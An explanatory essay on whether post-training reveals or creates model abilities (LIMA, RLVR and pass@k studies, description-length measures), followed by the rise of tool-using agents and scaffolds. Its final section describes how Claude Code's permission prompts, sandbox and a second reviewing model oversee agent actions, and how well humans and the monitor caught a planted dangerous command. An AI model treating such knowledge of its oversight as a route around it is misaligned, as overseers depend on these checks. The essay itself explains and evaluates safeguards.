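The simplest comparison comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so RLHF added almost nothing to the model's exam knowledge. But much of the purpose of RLHF is to teach a model to recognise what kind of answer a question needs, and a multiple-choice question already makes that clear.

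Two months later, Zhou and colleagues presented LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model that they had trained further on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and replies, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its replies as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues drew a general conclusion from this, the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as the claim that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training". Under this hypothesis, alignment then teaches the model which of the many formats it knows to use with people.

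In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues brought strong base models close to the tuned versions in their tests without any further training. They put a general instruction and three fixed examples of well-written replies before each request. They also compared base and tuned models word by word and found that the two mostly predicted the same next word. The differences were usually in style, such as how to open a reply or whether to add a disclaimer.

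Tuning was also becoming cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained Alpaca from Meta's smallest Llama model on 52,000 requests and replies generated with an OpenAI model. The data and training together cost less than $600. In the researchers' own small blind comparison, Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model. If a few hundred dollars of tuning could make a base model perform about as well as a commercial assistant, then most of the cost of building one had to be in pretraining.

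### Style without ability

Alpaca seemed successful because its judges could see its style more easily than its errors. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained a series of open models to imitate ChatGPT. People comparing the replies at first rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT. But on benchmarks, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

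This result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, though people often cite it against cheap tuning. If tuning only brings out what a base model can already do, then tuning a weak base model should make it sound like ChatGPT without giving it ChatGPT's knowledge. The result does undermine the use of human preferences as evidence of ability, including LIMA's 43% figure.

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) produced more direct evidence against the hypothesis. They trained models from three families on increasing numbers of examples and scored them on benchmarks instead of asking people which reply they liked. A handful of examples was enough to teach the style of an answer, but scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising with more data, following a power law like the ones that describe pretraining. If the models had already had the full ability and lacked only the format,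 their scores should have levelled off once they had learned the format.

The hypothesis can still hold if an ability can be present to different degrees, so that a model may have an ability even if it takes a thousand examples to make it reliable. But the hypothesis then needs some measure of how much training is too much to count as revealing an ability rather than creating it, which Zhou and colleagues had not given.

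### Rewards for right answers

By then, developers had begun using a different kind of reward to train models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and returns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming, it runs the code against tests. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

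RLVR uses most of the same methods as RLHF, but replaces the model of human preferences with an answer key. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) presents both as optimizing the objective that OpenAI used for summaries, which is reward minus a KL penalty.

A popular algorithm called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt i gets the advantage

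Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ the group's average reward, σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. Then r̄ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the first kind and lowers that of the second. If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model then learns nothing from the problem, although problems it cannot solve are the ones from which it has most to learn.

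RLVR is an alignment technique only in a weak sense. A user who asks for the answer to an equation wants the right one, but the reward doesn't depend on anything else the user might want. It resembles the automated rewards that some safety researchers had hoped to steer laboratories away from. Even the KL penalty is optional, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, left it out when they compared algorithms to avoid limiting the models. Researchers had also used reinforcement learning to train systems that mastered Atari games and Go before anyone applied it to chatbots. RLVR is therefore better described as capabilities training that uses tools and experience from alignment research. If it creates new abilities, we learn a lot about post-training but little about what alignment techniques did for ChatGPT.

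The two kinds of training can do surprisingly separate jobs. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 35% of the problems when trained with GRPO alone, and 61% when first trained on correct worked solutions. It solved 69% when first trained instead on just eight three-line examples with wrong arithmetic, such as one giving the sum of 655 and 115 as 26.

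The eight examples can only have taught the model how to lay out an answer, so the correct reasoning must have come from somewhere else. Misra and colleagues concluded that the model discovers it through reinforcement learning. But the result would be the same if the base model could already reason through these problems and reinforcement learning made it do so more often. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what the base model can do when given many attempts at each problem.

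### Many attempts at one problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. OpenAI's Codex researchers estimated it by drawing n attempts, counting the c right ones and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts, and 56 of them contain no right answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

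Comparing pass@k before and after training can distinguish a more reliable model from a more able one. Imagine a base model that solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training it solves eight of them every time and the other two never:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 34% | 80% |
| 16 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 80% |

An ordinary user would much prefer the trained model. But training didn't enable it to solve any new problems, and it can no longer solve two that it could solve before. This becomes apparent only with 16 or more attempts.

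A high pass@256 is reasonable evidence that a model has a latent capability, since picking the right answer out of 256 attempts adds at most 8 bits of information per problem. It doesn't show that the capability is usable, because a user who could recognize the right answer would seldom need to ask the model for it.

Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of getting a given question right. Pass@k is more reliable for programming, where guessing almost never produces code that passes every test.

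### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether RLVR gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. For mathematics, they compared four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained model. Tests on programming and on mathematics with pictures showed the same pattern, though the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

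To check for guesswork, the researchers read each model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, those it got right less than 5% of the time. At least one attempt contained correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the result on school mathematics. On the AIME, the check covered only six or seven problems per model, too few to settle much.

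They also saw this narrowing in one of their own training runs, where accuracy with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. This is probably because training concentrates on whichever solutions succeed early, which makes the model's attempts more alike. Making the trained model's word choices more random reversed only some of the decline.

None of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested came close to making full use of the base model's abilities. The trained models' accuracy with one attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. By this measure, the base model had many latent solutions, and RLVR made only some of them usable.

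Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from long worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and it beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Gudibande and colleagues had earlier found that copying ChatGPT's replies added little, so the effect of imitation probably depends on what the examples contain. A short answer shows a model how the result should look, while a long worked solution also shows how to reach it.

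A later experiment shows that some of the gains from RLVR are on problems the model could already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model answered wrongly before RLVR and correctly after it. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, and its first attempt was right 23.5% of the time on average. The researchers concluded that short training mainly makes existing abilities more dependable, but that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

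### Where training went further

Other researchers soon found tasks on which the base model never catches up. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on a mixture of subjects. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, both models solved problems that their base models did not. The larger model also stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME at every number of attempts, which contradicts what Yue and colleagues found at the same size. The researchers warned that pass@k depends on settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words, so results from two laboratories may differ for reasons unrelated to ability.

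*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more dramatic case. It uses newly invented families of programming problems, including some that the starting model never solved, however many times it tried. Reinforcement learning brought almost no reward for a long time, and then the model's accuracy abruptly rose to near-perfect. A model can't learn this way without earning some reward, so it must have earned some, for example from a very rare success or a partly correct solution. But it is hard to describe going from no success in many attempts to nearly constant success as choosing a different format.

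These findings conflict less than they first appear to. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled what its models saw at each stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Easier problems left the model nothing to discover, and harder ones produced no successes to reward. Most of the studies that found no new abilities used standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers thoroughly.

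Cai and colleagues built a training method around that edge. They let a model try each problem 256 times and picked 20 that it solved rarely or not at all. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to these, and they trained the original model on the solutions before continuing with GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. Because the method includes help from a teacher, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can cross the boundary.

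Nearly all these experiments used small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion parameters, without giving it any human-written worked solutions. During an initial "discovery" phase, the model solved more problems within 1,024 attempts. That number levelled off during a longer "sharpening" phase, while accuracy with one attempt continued to climb. After the first stage of training, the model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 65.3% for a model a tenth of its size after the same stage. After the second stage, it scored 92.5%.

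Their procedure also avoided the limit that a strong KL penalty sets. In the first stage, they used a very weak penalty and replaced its reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. In the second stage, they removed the penalty.

For tasks that need tools, the evidence is thinner. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They gave the trained model and the starting model 64 attempts each at 300 problems, with up to five rounds of searching. The trained model solved 251 and the starting model 243. On questions where one search depended on the result of another, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, the trained model solved five problems that the starting model had not, and failed one that the starting model had solved.

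Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities, but the differences they measured are too small to support that. Across all 300 problems, the trained model solved 13 that it had missed before training and missed 5 that it had solved. If each of those 18 had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. They also found that training shifted the model towards search strategies it already used. Their comparison with imitation has stronger evidence behind it. On questions that needed linked searches, the reinforcement-trained model solved nine problems that a version trained on expert demonstrations of the same training problems missed, while the reverse happened only once.

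### The shortest program

In 2026 several groups tried to replace the question of whether an ability is "there" with something measurable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information someone must add to a model to get a given performance out of it. A task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, how often each input comes up, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average:

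C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program may also use a model with parameters θ, the conditional complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would need to process English. If it could call a good language model, it might need only a few lines of instructions. The difference in length between the two programs measures the information that the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many complex tasks become simple once a program can use a pretrained model.

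Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The researchers built theirs in three ways. The program could contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples on which it then trained the model, or a small set of extra parameters. This puts LIMA's thousand examples and Lin's prompt on the same scale, as programs of different lengths. They tried them on three open models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and found some very short ones:

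- With no help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest to 72.2%.
- A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better.
- A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4, on a standard scale that runs to 100.

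These results support the hypothesis for a good score, but reaching the best score often took a far longer program. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it took about 600 kilobytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on a test of following instructions. For the smallest model on GSM8K, it took 6.2 gigabytes, or about 16 bits per parameter, which is enough to replace the whole model. A program that long can hardly count as bringing out what the model already contained. This also explains how Zhou and Raghavendra could both be right, since a little information produces most of the performance and each further improvement requires steadily more.

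Post-training then shortened the program needed for good performance. Afterward, programs longer than about a kilobyte brought hardly any further gain. In this framework, unlocking an ability means reducing that length.

But post-training also raised the maximum. The smallest model's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and the researchers found no program that got the pretrained model that far. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the developers had included training data for both benchmarks in post-training. Undiscovered programs that are shorter or better may also exist. Even so, one would expect a higher maximum if post-training taught the model something as well as making it easier to use.

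The measure is also limited because it counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. A short prompt that takes a month to discover counts as simple, even though the ability is effectively unavailable to an ordinary user.

### Practical reach and surprise

Li and Liu start from the probabilities of a model's replies. Borrowing the mathematics of free energy from physics, they write post-training as minimising

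F(q) = E_q[E(x, y)] + β KL(q ‖ p₀),

where p₀ is the base model, q the trained one, E_q the average over q's replies, and E(x, y) an "energy" that is low for replies the training favours. With reinforcement learning, the energy is the negative of the reward, and the minimum is the reweighting formula that applied to summaries. With examples to imitate, one can choose the energy as

E(x, y) = −β log[p_demo(y|x) / p₀(y|x)],

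where p_demo is how often the examples contain reply y. So imitation and reinforcement learning can both be ways of reweighting what a base model already does. Imitation is not bound to reveal, nor reinforcement learning to create.

A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask which behaviour it can produce within a realistic budget of attempts, search and training. They call this its accessible support. Raising the probability of behaviour inside it is elicitation, and enlarging it is creation. They distinguish four situations:

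1. **Common behaviour.** The model already does what the examples show, and training makes it steadier. Much instruction following belongs here.
2. **Rare behaviour.** A full solution turns up occasionally in many attempts, and training makes it frequent. This can produce large jumps on benchmarks that look like new abilities.
3. **Behaviour behind a barrier.** Success depends on a chain of unlikely steps, so the model needs search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps to get there.
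4. **Unsupported behaviour.** Neither the model's attempts nor the examples ever contain it, so training has nothing to work with.

Some arithmetic shows why barriers matter. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, it will get all ten right about once in ten billion attempts. If something checks each step and saves the successes, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in total. The same reward for right answers could therefore create an ability in one training setup but not in another.

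Li and Liu ran no experiments, and they offer no standard way to measure accessible support. Their boundary also depends on the sampling budget. An ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts is out of reach with a budget of 256 attempts but within reach with 10,000. This dependence comes more from the question itself than from a flaw in their account, but it means that a claim that post-training created an ability is incomplete unless it states the budget.

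Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from its training examples. Leike, by then at Anthropic, supervised the work. Before each example, one records how surprised the model is by the right answer, in bits, and then trains on that example. The excess description length is the total surprise minus what the finished model would show on the same number of new examples:

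EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ\*).

Here ℓ is the model's surprise at answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ\*) is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. Suppose the model's surprise at five answers is 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits, for a total of 10, and the finished model's surprise at a new answer is 1 bit. The finished model would still have 5 bits of surprise over five new answers, so it has absorbed the other 5 bits, which help it with new questions. If the answers are random, it should absorb about zero bits, however long it trains.

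When training elicits an existing ability, the model learns which ability to use from the first few examples and little from later ones, so the bits it absorbs per example fall from the start. When training teaches a new ability, the bits per example may rise at first, because the model has to learn several pieces before any of them helps with new questions. Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning. Teaching a model multiplication in advance shifted a related task from the second pattern to the first and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

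That experiment comes close to showing that the two kinds of learning really are different, because the researchers moved a task from one kind to the other by supplying the missing skill. But the theory so far covers only training on examples, and nobody has extended it to reinforcement learning, where the dispute is sharpest.

The distinction also matters for safety because someone with little data and money may be able to bring out a latent dangerous ability, whereas teaching a model an ability it lacks requires more information. Evaluators can't tell whether an ability is latent or absent from a low score when the model is simply asked.

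### Where "unlock" is justified

For chat, it is largely accurate to say that post-training reveals abilities. A prompt with three examples, training on a thousand good replies, or a few kilobytes of added information can each produce much of the improvement in following ordinary requests, and all are too small to contain the knowledge in the model's replies. The description fits the improvements users noticed in InstructGPT and ChatGPT better than it fits the last few points of a benchmark score.

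Describing post-training as unlocking abilities also leaves out the abilities it weakens. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments, using data from about 208,000 participants. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and the gap grew in newer generations of one model family. The loss is small on average, and few users want an assistant that reproduces human errors, but it means that post-training changes more than a model's style.

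For reasoning, "unlock" fits short training on familiar mathematics, where the base model usually finds the same answers if it has enough attempts. It does not fit training on the invented programming problems. For long training of very large models, the evidence suggests some discovery followed by a great deal of sharpening. Tang and colleagues describe the discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", but "unlocking" explains little unless one also says how many attempts the base model had.

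On long tasks, there is almost no difference between revealing an ability and creating one. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task in more than a third of its attempts, but at 90% it will finish only about once in 38,000. In a test with 256 attempts, the less reliable model would almost certainly fail every time and appear unable to do the task, while the more reliable one would succeed, even though it may have learned no new kind of step. Outside a test, an agent can't simply start again after sending the wrong email or deleting the wrong file. Extra attempts may not be available, so a model gains the ability to do such tasks by becoming more reliable.

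## 2023 to 2026: from chat to agents that act

A chatbot writes text, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent runs commands, edits files and fills in forms, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them. Both can use the same language model. Turning a chatbot into an agent requires a scaffold and a model that keeps following instructions for a whole task rather than a single reply.

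### One bug fix, step by step

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, describe a scaffold for fixing bugs in software. One of their examples involves a file of 3,093 lines that solves equations in whole numbers and needs an extra check before it classifies an equation. A run on a bug like this goes roughly as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, some instructions and a list of commands it may use.
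2. The model writes a little reasoning and one command, for example to search for a file by name.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the reply, runs it on a computer and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.
4. The model asks to open the file, and the scaffold returns at most 100 numbered lines of it.
5. The model writes that it needs to check that all the powers are the same, and supplies new text for lines 404 to 407.
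6. The scaffold replaces those lines and checks that the result is valid code. If it isn't, the scaffold discards the edit and asks the model to try again.
7. The model can run tests and make more changes until it submits its work. In the experiments, the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed once a run had cost $4.

The model only writes text, and the scaffold does everything else, including controlling what stays in the model's context. SWE-agent, for example, shortens all but the last five results to a single line each, because long, outdated output distracts the model and costs money.

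Instruction following matters more in this loop than in chat. A person can make sense of a badly formatted answer, but a scaffold needs a command it can recognise in each reply.

### AutoGPT

The idea became popular before it worked well. Davidson and colleagues recount that in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, a program called AutoGPT was the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AutoGPT gave GPT-4 access to the internet and prompted it to break a goal into subtasks, put them in order, save them and carry them out. In principle, a person could type in a goal and AutoGPT would pursue it without further help.

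The agents of 2023 could rarely finish difficult tasks. In one set of tests that Davidson and colleagues describe, agents could usually search a computer's files for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet. AutoGPT's design seems to have hurt its performance. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared it with a basic agent that used the same model, had a short prompt and could only run shell commands and Python code, and AutoGPT did noticeably worse (METR, 2024).

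Even the basic agent, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, succeeded on only 30% of METR's 195 tasks, which METR had chosen to be moderately easy. Someone using AutoGPT would therefore have had to check everything and redo most of it. This plausibly explains why so many people tried AutoGPT and so few kept using it, although METR did not measure how people used the program.

### The same scaffold with and without post-training

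METR's main experiment comes close to testing whether post-training made agents usable. METR ran the GPT-4 base model and OpenAI's later versions of it in the same basic scaffold. The base model succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June 2023 version on 30%. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's most sophisticated scaffold.

METR then spent considerable effort trying to improve the scaffold. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions. At each step, the agent proposed eight actions and took the one with the highest predicted rating. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

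For GPT-4, post-training contributed much more than scaffolding did. The basic agent read commands from ordinary text, so the gain didn't come from a special tool-calling format. But METR had spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the base model, which might have scored well above 5% with more work. Question answering and reasoning also made up about 60% of the weighted score, so the tasks were more chat-like than a day of software engineering. OpenAI's post-training combined several methods, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

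### Learning to use tools

Developers can also train a model to use particular tools. Davidson and colleagues estimated the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, for a gain of more than 20, although the extra training took only about 0.1% of the original compute. It showed no gain on translation, even though it could call a translator.

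WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with a web browser, learned from human demonstrations and comparisons, as InstructGPT did. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved its answers more than making the model about 13 times larger, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. WebGPT is a clear example of using methods from alignment research to train a model to act.

A scaffold can also improve performance by using more computing when the model runs. One scaffold, LATS, lets a model try several actions, test its code, reflect on its failures and return to a more promising attempt. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming benchmark when GPT-4 was given only a few worked examples. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 10, but each problem cost about 80 times as much to run with LATS.

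They also warned that the measure doesn't work when a model without tools can't do the task at all. In 2023, one agent planned a chemical synthesis, looked up the manual for a laboratory robot and sent it instructions. A model with no connection to a robot couldn't do that, however much more pretraining it received.

### An interface built for a model

Yang and colleagues redesigned the commands a model used without changing the model. They tested the resulting system, SWE-agent, on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects, where a solution counts only if the project's tests pass. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5%. The best earlier system, which used Claude 3 Opus, solved 3.8%. It searched for relevant files, gave them to the model and asked for a fix in a single reply. The same method solved only 1.3% with GPT-4 Turbo.

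On a subset of 300 problems, the researchers also tried giving GPT-4 Turbo an ordinary command line:

| Method | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, with relevant files supplied | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's commands | 18.0% | $1.67 |

Letting the model act, see the result and act again added about 8 percentage points, and the purpose-built commands added another 7. The larger gain from the loop makes sense, since a programmer who could never run the code would also do badly.

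Small changes to the interface had large effects on the success rate, and a tool that suits people may not suit a model. Without the special editing command, success fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. With a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many programs for people do, success was 12.0%, lower than with no search tool (15.7%). People skip matches that look irrelevant, but the model tended to go through every one, which could use up its budget before it had fixed anything.

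### How much the scaffold still matters

Companies have since put much more work into scaffolds. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name) edit a user's files, run commands and come with elaborate prompts. METR (2026) found no sign that they do far better than a simple loop. It measured time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than a simple loop in 50.7% of resamplings of the data. With GPT-5, Codex had a longer one than METR's own scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

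METR's agents worked alone, whereas people who use Claude Code and Codex often check on the agent and redirect it. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. These products may therefore have made models more widely used mainly by making them easier to direct and check, an effect that can't be measured in a test without people.

Scaffolds mattered more in other 2026 measurements. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Opus 4.7 was the strongest of the three Anthropic models, so Starace rejected the prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. For GPT-5.5, the largest difference was 6 points.

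Good scaffold design probably adds less than 28 points. The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it. The weakest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, and Starace ran all the models with their reasoning modes off.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared cost and accuracy on a public leaderboard with 18 models. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made a model about 100 times cheaper to run at the same accuracy, and scaffolds explained more of the variation in the data than models did. Most of their comparisons use one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, so another baseline might give quite different results. They found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. They speculate that Anthropic may train its models inside its own scaffold, in which case it makes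 little sense to credit the performance to the model or the scaffold alone.

Newer models need less help with tasks that were hard for older ones. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when their scaffolds supplied extra tools. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had finished the game from screenshots alone, with no maps, navigation aids or other game-state information. To make its comparison of language models fair, SWE-bench now runs them in a simple loop with only a command line. This also means that such a loop is enough to get useful results.

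This is compatible with what Starace found, because a model may no longer need a complicated scaffold for last year's task but still gain from one on a harder task. Models can clearly do more in a plain loop than they could when AutoGPT came out, and that improvement comes from the models themselves.

The tasks have become very long. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens. The payments company Stripe reported using it to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, spent more than a week on largely autonomous research in genomics. Anthropic and its customers chose these successes, so they show what the model can do at its best but not how often it fails. The cost of long runs has also become part of measuring them. METR (2026) has proposed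 an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would each achieve the same improvement on a problem.

### From 99% to 99.9%

Agents can become useful rather suddenly even if models improve smoothly. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, if steps succeed or fail independently and if one failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

pⁿ.

Going from 99% to 99.9% per step therefore raises success on a 100-step task from 37% to about 90%.

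The effect on use depends on what failure costs. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An agent can attempt it first, but the person then needs 15 minutes to check the result and has to do the whole task by hand if the agent failed. The average time with the agent is 15 + 60(1 − pⁿ) minutes:

| Success per step | Success on 100 steps | Average time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 67 minutes |
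| 99% | 37% | 53 minutes |
| 99.5% | 61% | 39 minutes |
| 99.9% | 90% | 21 minutes |

At 98% the agent wastes time. At 99% it saves seven minutes, which may not be worth the effort. At 99.9% it saves almost two thirds of the working time. A benchmark that scored single steps would show an improvement of less than two percentage points across the whole table, but the agent might go from being worth using for almost nobody to being worth using for most people.

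Making a tenth as many errors per step also lets an agent take on tasks about ten times as long. If an employer requires an 80% success rate, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can handle tasks of up to 22 steps, while one that is right 99.9% of the time can handle up to 223.

The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal. Suppose an agent gets every step right on nine tasks in ten, but only 90% of steps right on the tenth because it misunderstood the request. Its average success per step is still 99%. But because its errors are concentrated in a few runs, it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% it would complete if errors were independent.

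The assumption that one failure ruins the task matters just as much. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a 99% success rate per step works like 99.9%. SWE-agent's check on edits does this on a small scale by catching broken code before the model builds on it. Starace found that on the harder questions, the two scaffolds with a separate planning stage recovered more often from mid-run errors. How often an error ruins the task therefore depends partly on the scaffold.

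Measured time horizons allow a rough test of the formula. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the tasks an agent completes half the time would be about 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time (log 0.5 / log 0.8). The measurements in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a ratio of about five. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Usefulness should then also rise more gradually than in the table, though still much more steeply than performance on single steps.

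### Fewer questions for the user

An agent that can work for hours is of limited use if it stops every few minutes to ask for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code was originally designed to read files freely but ask before changing one or running most commands. Anthropic worried that constant requests slowed people down and taught them to click "approve" without looking.

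In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, a set of limits enforced by the operating system. Claude Code can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers, and it needs permission only to go outside those limits. *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of Anthropic's announcement, reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Anthropic also launched a version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, so a developer can start a task on the web, leave, and review the finished changes later (InfoQ, *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code*, 2025).

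The next step was to replace most of the remaining requests with an automatic check. In August 2026 Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. A second model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the decision. Users had been approving 97% of requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, so they could be critical when a question seemed worth their attention. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who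 had already seen at least 50 requests caught about 5%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But the gap is so large that it would probably remain in a fairer test. A person who approves nearly everything provides little protection, so an automatic check could do better.

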